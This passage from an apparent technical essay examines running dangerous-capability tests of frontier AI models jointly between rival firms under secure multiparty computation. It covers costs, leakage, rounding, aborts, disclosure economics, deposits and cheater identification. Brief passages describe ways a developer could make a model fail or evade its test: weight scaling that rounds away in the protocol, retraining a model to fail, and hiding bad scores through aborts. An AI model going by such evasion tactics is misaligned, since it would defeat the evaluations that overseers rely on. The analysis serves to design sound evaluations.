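Even these figures are hard to compare. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports about five minutes per token for its system, whereas the 164 seconds in the table cover only a further token after the first. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about 8 minutes for BumbleBee instead of 14, presumably because the test conditions differed. Das and colleagues could directly compare only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems.

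The two fastest approaches in the table rely on conditions that rivals may not meet. SIGMA needs the dealer, and NEXUS needs many questions at once. BumbleBee best matches how much two rivals trust each other, but it still assumes that both follow the protocol. It also lets A compute with its own unsplit weights, so a malicious A could switch weights partway through the run.

*PermLLM* (2024) is faster, but its security is doubtful. It reports about 3 seconds per token for a model with 6 billion weights, which it achieves by shuffling values into a random order and then processing them openly. Das and colleagues cite later attacks on such shuffling, including one that recovered weights, which makes PermLLM a poor choice for protecting a frontier model.

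Progress since 2024 has mostly made small models faster. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) improved on SIGMA by a factor of 1.24 to 1.50, but it still assumes semi-honest parties and uses a dealer. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues published a three-party system for malicious parties that runs the early language models BERT and GPT-2, but it requires an honest majority. They called malicious two-party inference for such models an open challenge.

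Researchers have since made progress on that challenge. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-party system, secure against malicious parties, that is 1.49 to 2.69 times as fast as its 2025 predecessor, Shark. In *SMASH*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report gains of up to 18.9 times over earlier frameworks secure against malicious parties, and say the performance of those frameworks collapses on large models. But a joint test would need a model hundreds of times larger than BERT or GPT-2.

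### Time and money for the three workloads

Das and colleagues extended the measured trends to a model with 405 billion weights. They estimate that one token would take about 6 minutes with SIGMA, 2.6 hours with PUMA and 13 hours with BumbleBee. They consider only the order of magnitude reliable, because the largest extrapolation is to 31 times the size of any model tested this way. An unprotected model with 70 billion weights takes a few hundredths of a second per token.

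The estimates below for the three workloads rest on these assumptions:

- The model has 405 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. Developers keep the sizes of their frontier models secret, and some models may well be larger.
- Each generated token takes 384 seconds on a pair of servers, as in the SIGMA projection.
- Reading is faster. In the leaderboard example, MPC took 12.3 seconds for 100 tokens with a 7-billion-weight model. SIGMA's time grows 17-fold from that size to 405 billion, which gives about 205 seconds per 100 tokens.
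- A fifth of the tokens in an agent task are generated, and the model reads the rest.
- A server with eight GPUs costs $30 an hour, so a pair costs $60.
- Doing without a dealer and protecting against malicious parties multiplies the time by 100. BumbleBee, which has no dealer, took 36 times as long as SIGMA on a model of the same size. Cheng and colleagues report that an earlier malicious system took about 5 times as long as a semi-honest one. Together these would give 180, but part of BumbleBee's delay comes from its slower hardware.

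| Workload | Cost with semi-honest parties and a dealer | Cost for rivals | Duration for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss on 1 million tokens | $34,000 | $3.4 million | 24 days on 100 pairs of servers |
| 1,000 answers of 2,000 tokens | $13 million | $1.3 billion | 2.4 years on 1,000 pairs |
| 100 agent tasks of 5 million tokens | $650 million | $65 billion | About 1,200 years on 100 pairs |

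The factor of 100 is the weakest assumption and could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction. Even so, the loss test looks feasible, at least for companies that spend billions on training. It might cost several times more than the table's estimate, because a fair test would use passages longer than 100 tokens, and attention takes more computation when there are more earlier tokens to compare. A party that stopped the run near the end would waste almost all of this money.

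The question set is too expensive unless the firms can process many questions together. NEXUS was about 30 times cheaper per token in a batch of 32 than with a single question. A similar saving would cut the cost to about $43 million, but nobody has shown it for a large model with malicious parties. The firms could also shorten the test. If 1,000 multiple-choice questions averaged 200 tokens each, the model could read them all and give its probabilities for the answer letters for about $700,000. However, it would have to answer without reasoning first, which may make a modern model much weaker.

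Agent tasks would take too long to run because each step depends on the one before, so adding servers doesn't help much. Even the semi-honest version with a dealer would take about 12 years per task. If the protocol for rivals were a thousand times faster, a run would still take more than a year.

The firms would probably have to put their servers in the same building. *Comet* (2025) reports that communication took over 90% of the running time for two models with about 7 billion weights on a 5 Gbps network. Distance adds a delay to every exchange. If a model has 100 layers and each layer needs 200 exchanges in sequence, a single token takes 20,000 exchanges. At 40 milliseconds per exchange, a typical delay between distant cities, the firms would wait over 13 minutes for each token. Inside one building, at 0.1 milliseconds per exchange, they would wait two seconds.

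The semi-honest version of the loss test would generate about 6 petabytes of traffic. If traffic also grew by a factor of 100, each of the 100 pairs would need an average of 24 gigabits per second over the 24 days, which is manageable over short cables.

The estimates cover two parties, and a third party, C, would add servers and connections. C could avoid this by splitting its test between A and B and letting them run the computation. A's weights would be as safe as before, because A would still hold one of the two pieces. C's questions would be exposed only if A and B worked together, and they may have little reason to, since A is the developer under test and B is its competitor.

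### What the run reveals about the model's design

MPC hides the numbers in a calculation, but the firms must know which calculation to perform. Das and colleagues note that the model's architecture, the dimensions of its matrices and the length of the text usually remain visible. B would therefore learn how many layers A's model has, how wide they are and which nonlinear functions it uses. A frontier developer may have spent a great deal finding a good design, and B could copy it without seeing any of the weights.

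The firms can hide the dimensions by agreeing on a standard shape that is larger than any of their models. A then fills the unused space with zeros. The extra layers don't change the result, because each layer adds its output to its input, and a layer of zeros adds nothing. For a model with 126 layers and lists of 16,384 numbers, a standard of 150 layers and 20,480 numbers would increase the arithmetic by 86%. Padding does not hide an unusual type of layer. The protocol could compute several types and secretly select one, but A would have to reveal any new type it had invented before the firms could include it.

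A mixture-of-experts model is harder to run in secret. Each layer has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. An ordinary computer skips the others, so the model can have a huge number of weights and still run quickly. If the protocol skipped them too, the firms would see which experts each token used. A knows its own model, so it might recognise, for instance, that a certain combination of experts responds to virology, and learn what B's hidden questions were about.

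Computing every expert and discarding the unwanted results would hide which experts the model uses. But if the model has 256 experts per layer and uses 8, the feed-forward steps would take 32 times as much work. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead selects the expert in secret before computing with it. With this method, a model 63 times larger took only 15.2 times as long to run. *SecureRouter* (2026), which assumes semi-honest parties, uses a related idea to choose between whole models and fetches the chosen model's weights by oblivious transfer.

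For the loss test, the firms could also process a large block of text at once and give every expert the same number of tokens. Experts with too few tokens would receive dummy tokens, and nobody could tell which token went where. Popular experts could not process all the tokens meant for them, which would make the model look slightly worse than it is. The largest mixture-of-experts model in the review by Das and colleagues had 16.4 billion weights and used about 2.8 billion of them per token.

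### Rounding and approximation errors

Secret sharing works on whole numbers, and the rounding this requires could change the score. Frontier models normally use floating-point numbers, which can represent very large and very small values, so the firms have to multiply every value by a fixed factor and round the result. With a factor of 4,096, for example, 0.3 becomes 1,229, which stands for 0.30005.

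Multiplying two such numbers puts the factor in the result twice, so the firms have to divide by it once. They can't do this by each dividing their own piece. In the earlier example, A and B held 98 and 986 as pieces of 84. If they each divided by 10 and dropped the remainder, they would get 9 and 98, which add up to 107 instead of 8. The protocol needs another exchange to correct this, and Ma and colleagues count such rescaling among the main remaining sources of overhead.

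Rounding could ruin a loss measurement. With a factor of 4,096, the smallest probability above zero is about 0.00024. A true probability of 0.0001 would become 0, and the loss for that token would be infinite. The firms can avoid this by never calculating the probability. If *z*ₖ is the model's raw score for the token that actually came next, the loss is

−ln *p* = ln(Σⱼ e^*z*ⱼ) − *z*ₖ,

and both terms are numbers of ordinary size.

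Approximating the nonlinear functions can do more damage. According to Cheng and colleagues, the 2023 system MPCFormer lost over 5% in accuracy by replacing these functions with simpler ones, while their own system kept the loss within 2%. On a 1,000-question test, a loss of two percentage points means 20 fewer correct answers, more than the chance error of about 14. Asking more questions would not remove this loss. Such errors also tend to lower the score, which favours A on a test of dangerous capabilities.

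The firms can measure the effect beforehand on public models, without any cryptography. They would run each model once normally and once with the protocol's rounding and approximations, then compare the scores. This takes little computation, but it doesn't guarantee that A's model will behave the same way.

A could even prepare its model to fail by multiplying one matrix by 10,000 and dividing the next by 10,000, where the two changes cancel out. The model would work as before in floating-point arithmetic, but in the protocol many weights in the second matrix would round to zero. If A's model is already on the market, the identity check described earlier would probably catch this, because the damaged version would assign low probability to the public model's answers. For an unreleased model, the protocol could check before the test that the weights in each matrix fall within an agreed range.

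## What an abort costs: lost results, one-sided knowledge and ambiguous silence

A test that runs for 24 days, at a cost of $3.4 million, gives every participant plenty of time to stop it. Suppose A, B and C are running their 1,000-question test on A's model and have agreed that A must take extra precautions if the model gets 600 or more right. An abort can do five kinds of harm, some of which can happen even if the party that quits doesn't know the score.

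| Harm | Who might cause it | Does that party have to see the result first? |
|---|---|---|
| The computation goes to waste | Any firm, or a broken server | No |
| A bad score stays hidden | A | Not if A can predict the score from its own tests |
| One firm learns its rivals' scores and gives nothing back | Any firm due to receive them | Yes |
| A restart gives somebody another look, or A a chance to change the model | Any firm | Usually |
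| Suspicion falls on A | B or C | No |

A fair protocol, in which nobody can quit after learning something, would therefore solve only part of the problem, because B could still waste the money or make A look guilty.

### Wasted runs and one-sided knowledge

Most aborts may well be accidents. The loss test in the earlier estimate occupies 200 servers for 24 days. If each server breaks down once every two years on average, the firms should expect six or seven breakdowns during the test. If a single breakdown ended the run, it would almost never finish. The firms can limit the damage by giving each pair of servers its own passages of text and repeating only the passage that a breakdown interrupts. They should use fresh random numbers for the repeat, as for any new calculation.

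These precautions don't help against a firm that intends to stop the run. If B leaves on the last day, A's saved pieces are useless without B's. A loses its share of the money. If it has promised not to release the model untested, it also loses 24 days of sales.

When A quits, it may be hiding a bad result. For example, A might read that its model got 734 questions right and then disconnect, leaving B and C with only a notice that the run has ended. A at least knows about the danger and can act on it, but nobody else can check whether it does.

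One-sided knowledge matters most when several firms enter models. Suppose firms A, B and C enter models in the same test of programming skill, and B reads the results first: 734 for A, 690 for B and 655 for C. B then leaves, knowing that it is behind A and ahead of C, and can time its next release accordingly. A and C have paid for most of the computation and learned nothing. If B does this whenever it is behind, it will be first in every published ranking.

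These problems all get worse with more participants. Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues, in *On Combining Privacy with Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*, give the example of an election that any single voter can disrupt. If each firm's equipment independently ends 5% of runs, joint tests with three firms will lose 14% of their runs, and those with six will lose 26%.

### What a restart gives away

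After an abort, the firms will probably want to try again. Ishai and colleagues describe what happens when most of the parties may be corrupted and the firms expel a cheat after each abort and restart, as in the honest-majority method. With *t* corrupted parties, the adversary can see up to *t* + 1 results and change its own inputs between runs.

For some calculations the extra results are harmless. In a yes-or-no vote, a corrupted group that sees the total can subtract its own votes and learn how many honest parties voted yes. Another count with different corrupted votes tells it nothing new. (The group can still use the restarts to influence the outcome, for example by forcing a tie.)

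Expelling a party and starting again is riskier in a model test. Commitments stop B from changing its questions between attempts, but the second run can still reveal a score that the firms didn't agree to release. Suppose B and C each supply 500 questions, and the firms agree to release only the total number of correct answers. B sees the total, 734, and quits. The others expel B and repeat the test with only C's questions, which gives 380. Anyone who knows both numbers can work out that the model got 354 of B's questions right, a breakdown that A never agreed to release.

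A can also restart until it gets a lucky score. Suppose its model has a true success rate of 62%, just above the limit, and every attempt uses 1,000 fresh questions. The model will score below 600 about 9% of the time. If A can quit after each bad result and try again, it has a 61% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. To prevent this, the firms should keep the same questions and fix any random numbers, including the noise they add to the score, before the first attempt. A restart would then produce the same result as the run it replaces.

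A similar practice has already distorted a public ranking. In Chatbot Arena, users vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions privately in the lead-up to releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking, but they disclosed this and ran their own experiment with private versions. The paper recommends publishing every submitted result, with no option to retract it. Under security with abort, the firms can adopt that rule but the protocol cannot enforce it, because quitting before the others receive the score has the same effect as retracting it.

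Selection distorts a score less when the versions are similar, since near-copies tend to do well or badly together. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions can require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Because outsiders don't know how many versions a developer tried, Yang and Chen ask how many hidden attempts there could have been before the published result would no longer hold.

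The firms can do the same with A's score. A model with a true success rate of 60% would get 560 or fewer questions right about 0.5% of the time. In ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one such score is about 5%. So a published score of 560 would be fairly good evidence that the model is below the limit if A made up to ten attempts, but not if it made 50.

Unlike readers of a public ranking, B and C can count A's attempts, because A can't start a joint run without them. The count is less useful if A retrains its model after each score, a case Yang and Chen exclude from their guarantee because the versions are then no longer a fixed set. A may have a good reason to retrain, such as removing a dangerous skill the test has just revealed. But it may instead have taught the model to fail the test, and the next score would look the same either way. The firms should at least record that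 the earlier model never completed its test.

### When silence is bad news

B and C may be able to infer the score from A's behaviour without seeing it. A would presumably want to publish a good score, so an abort suggests that the score was bad. Two economists worked out this argument in 1981 for sellers who know more about their products than buyers do.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent about the number of apples but may not lie. If the label promises "at least six", a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best to state the true number.

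Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a general proof that a seller's reports must reveal everything that matters to the buyer. A seller can always disclose everything, so it will choose a vaguer report only if that report leaves buyers thinking at least as well of the product as the full truth would. Buyers therefore never underrate a product. Rational buyers are also right on average, so they can't overrate one either.

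If the argument held for the joint run, aborts would be almost harmless. The protocol can sign the score, so A cannot lie about it. B and C would treat every abort as the worst possible score, so A would let the run finish if its score were any better.

However, Milgrom's proof assumes that buyers can tell when a seller is holding something back, which means they must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggested studying cases where nobody can check how much a seller knows, but did not pursue the idea.

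Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about forecasts that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that shareholders can't be sure the managers have a forecast. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, sets out the model again. A seller receives information with probability *p*, and a seller without any cannot prove that it has none. Sellers with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for sellers with no news. If *G* is the share of informed sellers whose news is bad enough to hide, the probability that a silent seller is innocent is

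(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + *pG*).

In a joint run, a broken server corresponds to the missing forecast, and A cannot easily prove that it did not unplug the server.

Dye's 1985 analysis covered only nonproprietary information, whereas a model's score is proprietary because rivals can use it to plan their own products. An honest developer might therefore abort the run to protect a commercial secret, which is another innocent explanation for silence.

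### How much one abort proves

Let *d* be the share of models that are dangerous and *f* the share of harmless models whose runs fail for innocent reasons. If the owners of dangerous models always abort, Bayes' rule gives

Pr[dangerous, given an abort] = *d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*f*).

Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous and all 20 of their runs abort. If 5% of the 80 harmless models' runs also abort by accident, that adds four aborts, and the probability that an aborted run involved a dangerous model is 20/24, or 83%. If 30% abort by accident, that adds 24 aborts, and the probability falls to 20/44, or 45%.

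If the failure rate is again 5% and a rival also secretly stops 20% of all runs, a harmless model completes its test with a probability of 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%. The other 24% of tests on harmless models abort, and the probability that a model is dangerous after an abort is 51%.

The rival gains most from stopping the run if nobody suspects it. Observers who know only about the accidents will raise their estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 83% when the run stops, even if the model is harmless. If they allow for sabotage, the rival does less damage to A, but the owner of a dangerous model can blame the rival for the stop. This excuse works even if the rival has never stopped a run, as long as observers think it might have.

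Repeating the test can separate accidents from concealment. A harmless run with a 5% accident rate fails twice in a row only once in 400 tests. A persistent rival is a different matter, as these probabilities of danger show:

| Reason that harmless runs fail | After one abort | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% accidents | 83% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% accidents | 45% | 74% | 90% |
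| 5% accidents, and a rival who stops each run with a 20% chance | 51% | 81% | 95% |
| 5% accidents, and a rival who picks 20% of models and stops every attempt | 51% | 55% | 56% |

In the last row, further attempts add almost no information, because a harmless model that has been targeted behaves exactly like a dangerous one. The firms therefore have to find out who stopped the run.

The examples so far fix in advance which owners will abort. In Dye's model, owners decide by comparing their news with what others will infer from silence. Suppose A's model has a danger score that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a fraction *f* of all runs fail for innocent reasons. Let *c* be the average danger score that observers infer from an abort. A lets the run finish if its score is below *c* and quits if it is above.

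Aborted runs are then a mixture. Innocent failures make up *f* of all runs and have an average score of 50. Deliberate aborts make up (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*/100) of all runs and have an average score of (100 + *c*)/2. If observers are right on average, the whole mixture must average *c*, and solving for *c* gives

*c* = 100 / (1 + √*f*).

| Innocent failures | Score above which A quits | Share of models above that score | Average published score |
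|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0% | 50 |
| 0.3% | 95 | 5% | 47 |
| 5% | 82 | 18% | 41 |
| 24% (accidents and a rival) | 67 | 33% | 34 |
| 30% | 65 | 35% | 32 |

If no runs failed innocently, every owner except that of the most dangerous model would gain by publishing, as Grossman and Milgrom predict. But the share of owners who can pass off silence as an accident grows roughly with the square root of the accident rate, so even a low rate gives many of them cover. If 5% of runs fail innocently, the owners of the most dangerous 18% of models can hide among them. Cutting that share to 5% would require keeping innocent failures to about 0.3% of runs. More reliable servers would therefore make it harder to disguise a deliberate abort as an accident, as well as saving computing time.

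These calculations assume that observers draw the right conclusion from silence, and many people don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a game in which senders could disclose information to receivers or withhold it. Senders withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of their silence unless they got repeated feedback. B and C would probably do better than these volunteers, but customers and investors might not. There are also too few frontier models for anyone to get much feedback of this kind.

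Observers may later learn the result that an abort hid. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe managers who speak up only after investors have heard bad news from another source, to show that things are not as bad as feared. This reveals that the managers had the information all along. Likewise, A might abort after learning that its model's danger score is 88, and reveal the score only after an accident with the model has convinced everyone that it is 95.

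Penalties for silence can make it more common. Dye (2015) finds that, under a wide range of conditions, a seller who has to pay larger damages for withholding information discloses it less often. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller has told them nothing, so silence becomes more profitable. This is a reason to be cautious about deposits that go to B and C when A quits, though B and C are not buying anything from A and may be harder to placate.

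### Published scores as a biased sample

Aborts also distort estimates of how dangerous frontier models are in general, which policymakers may want to know. The published models look safer as the tests become less reliable. In the table above, the true average is 50, but the average published score is 41 with 5% innocent failures and 32 with 30%.

The bias can also hide a trend. Suppose the average danger score rises from 40 to 50, 60 and 70 over four generations of models, with a standard deviation of 10 within each generation, and every owner with a score above 60 aborts. The published averages would be 39, 47, 52 and 55. Readers would think the danger was levelling off when it was still rising as fast as before. The share of runs that ended in an abort would rise from 2% to 16%, 50% and 84%, so most of the evidence of the rise would be in the abort rate. Anyone who publishes the scores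 should publish the number of unfinished runs alongside them.

Small differences between models call for caution even without selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the next one down. Even before allowing for hidden attempts, they found that 391 lacked statistical support. In a joint ranking, an abort that hides a gap of a few questions may therefore conceal very little, but the loss is much greater when it hides a score far above a limit.

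### Refusing before the start

A sceptic could argue that aborts hardly matter, because a developer that expects a bad score will never begin. Goldreich lists three things that no protocol can prevent: refusing to take part, supplying false inputs and exiting early. Goldreich treats a party that stops before seeing its result as if it had refused to take part. Even guaranteed output delivery can't produce a score for a model that A never enters.

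The objection is strong because developers usually know a lot about their own models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists internal test results, including conflicting ones, among the information a developer could share with outside evaluators even at a minimal level of access. If A's own tests perfectly predict the result of B's hidden test, A gains nothing by waiting for the score and will decline to join any run it would have aborted.

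In practice the prediction will have some error, say a standard deviation of 40 questions. If A expects to get 734 questions right, it will almost certainly exceed the limit of 600, so it will refuse to start. If it expects 590, it has a 40% chance of reaching the limit, but it might well start anyway because it can still quit if the result is bad.

The harm from abort-only security therefore depends on how often a joint test surprises the developer. Suppose again that there are 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, and that the owners' own tests have identified 15 of the 20. Assume that the joint test classifies every model correctly, that 5% of harmless runs fail by accident, and that guaranteed delivery recovers the results of those runs. Under voluntary reporting, each owner publishes its result if it is good and otherwise says nothing.

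| | Voluntary reporting | Joint run with abort | Joint run with guaranteed delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models whose owners know they are dangerous | No report | Owners refuse | Owners refuse |
| 5 models whose owners wrongly think they are harmless | Reported as harmless | Owners see the score and abort | Exposed as dangerous |
| 80 harmless models | Reported as harmless | 76 confirmed, 4 fail by accident | 80 confirmed |

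Here, security with abort loses five exposures and four confirmations that guaranteed delivery would have produced. Observers can't tell these nine aborts apart, so to them each has a 5/9 (56%) chance of involving a dangerous model. This is less than the 83% found earlier because most owners of dangerous models have already stayed away.

The joint run has an important advantage over voluntary reporting even if anyone can stop it, because five dangerous models no longer appear on the list of harmless ones and their owners learn that the models are dangerous. If owners already knew about 19 of the 20 dangerous models, aborts would hide only one further model, but the joint test would add little to what the owners knew. If they knew about only five, the joint test would be much more valuable, but aborts would hide 15.

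Voluntary reporting also lets developers withhold more results for innocent reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to publish relevant evaluations and a risk classification for its model, while taking care "to protect commercially sensitive information". Such an exception may be reasonable, but it could cover almost any missing result. A refusal to take part in a joint test is similarly hard to interpret. If 20 of the 80 harmless developers in the example refused because of the expense or the risk to their secrets, the probability that a developer that refused was dangerous would be 15/35, or 43%. Outsiders still don't know why OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned their agreement in 2026.

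The firms could make a refusal more informative by signing up for the test before A has trained the model. A would not yet know the score, so it could not refuse to sign because of the score. If A pulled out later, B and C could treat the withdrawal much like an abort and disregard reasons, such as expense, that A already knew about when it signed.

Three of these harms don't arise when a firm refuses to start. A firm that refuses learns nobody else's score, wastes little computing time, and refuses openly, so B can't use a refusal to make A look guilty. Under security with abort, B can do all three kinds of damage after A has agreed in good faith. Voluntary reporting doesn't expose A to any of them, and A can still publish its own test results after a sabotaged run. B and C would then have to trust A's word again, which the joint run was supposed to make unnecessary.

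## Identifying and penalising the party that stops the run

The firms can guard against both sabotage and false excuses by choosing a protocol with identifiable abort, which lets them identify a party that stopped the run. They can then penalise that party.

### How a firm proves that it followed the protocol

The tags described earlier show that somebody announced a false number, but not who. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, in *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort*, give a formal definition of the stronger guarantee and a general way to achieve it:

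1. Each firm commits to its input and to the random numbers it will use.
2. Whenever the protocol calls for a message, the firm broadcasts it to all the others.
3. With the message, the firm sends a zero-knowledge proof that the protocol's program would produce exactly this message from the committed data.
4. If a proof is missing or wrong, the run stops and every honest firm records the same culprit.

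The guarantee covers only one culprit. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (2010) uses a definition in which, if several corrupted parties quit at once, the imaginary trusted party names only the one with the lowest number.

A proof for every message would require far too much computation for a language model, so in later protocols the firms investigate only after something has gone wrong. In *Cheater Identification on a Budget* (Baum, Melissaris and colleagues), the firms sign all their messages and commit to their random numbers. If the preparation of the Beaver triples fails, they open those random numbers, replay the preparation on their own computers and look for the first signed message that doesn't match. This reveals no secrets, because the firms make the triples before anyone enters weights or questions.

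Once the weights are in the run, A can't open all its random numbers without exposing the weights. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release* (Cohen, Doerner and colleagues, 2023) credits Baum and colleagues with the observation that the firms then need to open only the keys they use to check one another's pieces. Suppose B's key for A's pieces is the pair 37 and 205, and B committed to it beforehand. The tag for a piece of 448 is the remainder when 37 × 448 + 205 is divided by 997, which is 829. If A announces 458 with the tag 829, B complains and opens its key, and everyone can calculate that the tag for 458 should have been 202, so A is to blame. If A had announced 448 and B had complained anyway, everyone could have used the opened key to confirm that the tag was right, and B would be to blame.

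Withholding the score after reading it is the most damaging kind of abort, and probably the easiest to attribute. The protocol gives each firm a signed piece of the score, and every firm must broadcast its piece at the end. The other firms can then see who sent nothing or sent a piece without a valid signature.

Cohen and colleagues calculate that their changes to two standard building blocks add about 50% to the data traffic and three rounds of messages if nobody aborts, or about 100% and six rounds if somebody does. If the cost of a run rose in proportion to its traffic, the $3.4 million loss test would cost about $5.1 million if nobody aborted. This estimate is rough because published work on identifying cheats has dealt with much simpler calculations. Wang and colleagues, for example, applied their protocol to linear models, which have no resource-intensive nonlinear steps.

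The firms may not need this machinery. Cohen and colleagues accept that a small, closed group can investigate an abort by other means instead, and three AI companies with their servers in one building are such a group. But an investigator who examined A's machines might see parts of its weights, so A may prefer the machinery despite the extra traffic.

### Convincing somebody outside the run

When only two firms take part, a firm that followed the protocol knows that the other stopped the run, unless the network failed. But each firm will accuse the other, so a regulator can't tell from the accusations alone which one stopped it.

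The regulator needs public verifiability, which lets anyone check a claimed result using values posted on a public bulletin board. *Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability*, by Baum, Orsini and colleagues, shows how to combine this with identifiable abort, so that an outsider can either confirm the result or identify a party that cheated. Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues (2022) explain that auctions and electronic voting often need public identification because the people who supply the inputs don't run the servers. The outsider can have little work to do. In Rivinius (2025), *MPC with Publicly Identifiable Abort from Pseudorandomness and Homomorphic Encryption*, an outside client evaluates only a few simple cryptographic functions per input.

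Signatures settle disputes about false messages, because anyone can see that A signed the wrong number. They are less useful for missing messages. If B reports that A's 5,000th message never arrived, A can sign one now and claim to have sent it an hour ago.

A public bulletin board with a reliable clock solves most of this problem. B posts a complaint, and A has an hour to post the message on the board, encrypted for B. If A posts it, B can no longer deny having it. If A doesn't, everyone can see that A missed the deadline. The board carries almost no traffic while the run goes well, which is important when the firms exchange petabytes. A malicious B could slow the run severely by complaining about every message, so the firms should limit the number of complaints or charge for them.

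### When the network fails

Ishai and colleagues assume that every message sent in one round arrives by the start of the next, so a party whose message does not arrive must be at fault. On a real network, if B reports receiving nothing from A, A may have sent nothing, a cable may have failed, or B may be lying. A regulator who sees only that the run has stopped cannot tell which of these happened.

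The bulletin board helps if A's link to B has failed but A can still reach the board. If A loses all its connections, it will miss the deadline, whether the cause was a power cut or an attack that B secretly ordered. No cryptographic method can distinguish a crashed computer from one its owner unplugged. Identifiable abort therefore shows whose message is missing, but the firms have to find out why by other means.

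The firms can make disputes over a stopped run less common. Each firm could have two independent network connections, and a neutral operator could record power and cable faults in the building. Longer deadlines would also help, since an hour's grace adds little to a run of 24 days.

### Deposits that a quitter forfeits

A firm that knows it will be identified may still quit if the result is bad enough, but a deposit makes quitting more expensive. In *Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin*, Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues (2013) proposed a timed commitment, in which a party commits to a secret and locks up bitcoins that it loses if it doesn't reveal the secret by a deadline. Andrychowicz and colleagues extended the idea to any two-party computation in a second paper, but this required a change to Bitcoin to prevent outsiders from tampering with the form of a transaction.

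Bentov and Kumaresan, in *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, build their deposits from a simple device called claim-or-refund. The payer locks up money under a condition, and the recipient gets it by publishing data that meets the condition before a deadline. Otherwise it goes back to the payer. With deposits of $60 million, A and B could use it like this:

1. They run the test under security with abort, but the protocol gives each firm only one piece of the score and publishes a commitment to both pieces.
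2. A deposits $60 million, which B can claim by publishing both pieces by Friday.
3. B deposits $60 million, which A can claim by publishing A's piece by Thursday.
4. A publishes its piece and collects B's $60 million. B can now read the score.
5. B publishes both pieces and collects A's $60 million. A can now read the score, and neither firm has gained or lost money.

If B reads the score in step 4 and then goes silent, A gets its own deposit back on Friday and keeps B's. Nobody has to judge B's motives, because the network only checks whether the published data match the commitments. A bank could do the same with ordinary dollars. The firms should encrypt the score before splitting it, and both should hold the key, since otherwise anyone watching the deposits could also read the score. With more than two firms, the quitter pays every party it left without a result. Kumaresan, Vaikuntanathan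 and Vasudevan have made such protocols more efficient.

A serious gap remains because the penalty applies only to a party that quits after receiving the result. If A never publishes its piece, both firms get refunds and A pays nothing. A may do this if its own tests already lead it to expect a bad score. To deter this, each firm needs to make another deposit at the start of the run, which it forfeits if it fails to finish. This deposit does depend on identifying who stopped.

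Let *G* be what a firm gains by stopping, *D* its deposit and *p* the chance that the others identify it. Stopping brings in *G* and costs *pD* on average, so it doesn't pay if

*pD* > *G*, or *D* > *G*/*p*.

For a gain of $50 million, the deposit must exceed $50 million if identification is certain and $100 million if the chance is 50%.

The firms should use the largest plausible gain for *G* rather than the average, because a firm that has seen the score can choose to quit only when it gains by doing so. Suppose a score above the limit would delay A's release by 30 days, costing A $20 million a day, and A thinks there is a 10% chance of such a score. The average gain from quitting is $60 million, but once A has seen a bad score, it stands to save $600 million by quitting, so a $60 million deposit won't stop it.

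Honest firms also lose deposits. If a firm's equipment accidentally ends 1% of runs, a $50 million deposit costs it an average of $0.5 million a run. A $100 million deposit costs the same if accidents escape blame half the time, as deliberate stops do, but $1 million a run if an honest firm always admits that its server broke.

Allowing one retry would sharply reduce this cost. If the firm may repeat the failed part of the run with the same inputs and random numbers, and loses its deposit only after a second failure, the chance of losing the deposit by accident falls to 0.01% and the average cost to $5,000. This assumes that the two failures are independent, which they won't be if the same fault causes both.

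### Revealing the result in small steps

The firms can also reduce the gain from quitting by revealing the result so slowly that nobody gets far ahead. Gordon traces this approach, called gradual release, to a 1980 suggestion by Manuel Blum. In a joint test, A and B would each receive an encrypted copy of the score, and each would hold the key to the other's copy. They would then take turns, each sending one bit of the key it holds with a proof that the bit is correct.

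If B quits just after receiving a bit, it is one bit ahead. If B is missing 30 bits, it has to try about a billion keys, while A is missing 31 and has to try about two billion. At a billion keys a second, that takes B one second and A two. But if B has 1,000 times as much computing power as A, it could quit when it needed one more day of searching, and A would need 2,000 days. This matters here because AI companies own enormous numbers of processors. Gordon describes a remedy by Dan Boneh and Moni Naor, a commitment that many processors can't force open any faster than one. The remedy relies on an unproved assumption.

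Gordon and Katz (2010), in *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, raise the more basic objection that somebody has to decide whether A should spend the computing time to recover the score. If B knows how much time A would spend before giving up, it can quit while recovering the score would still take slightly more.

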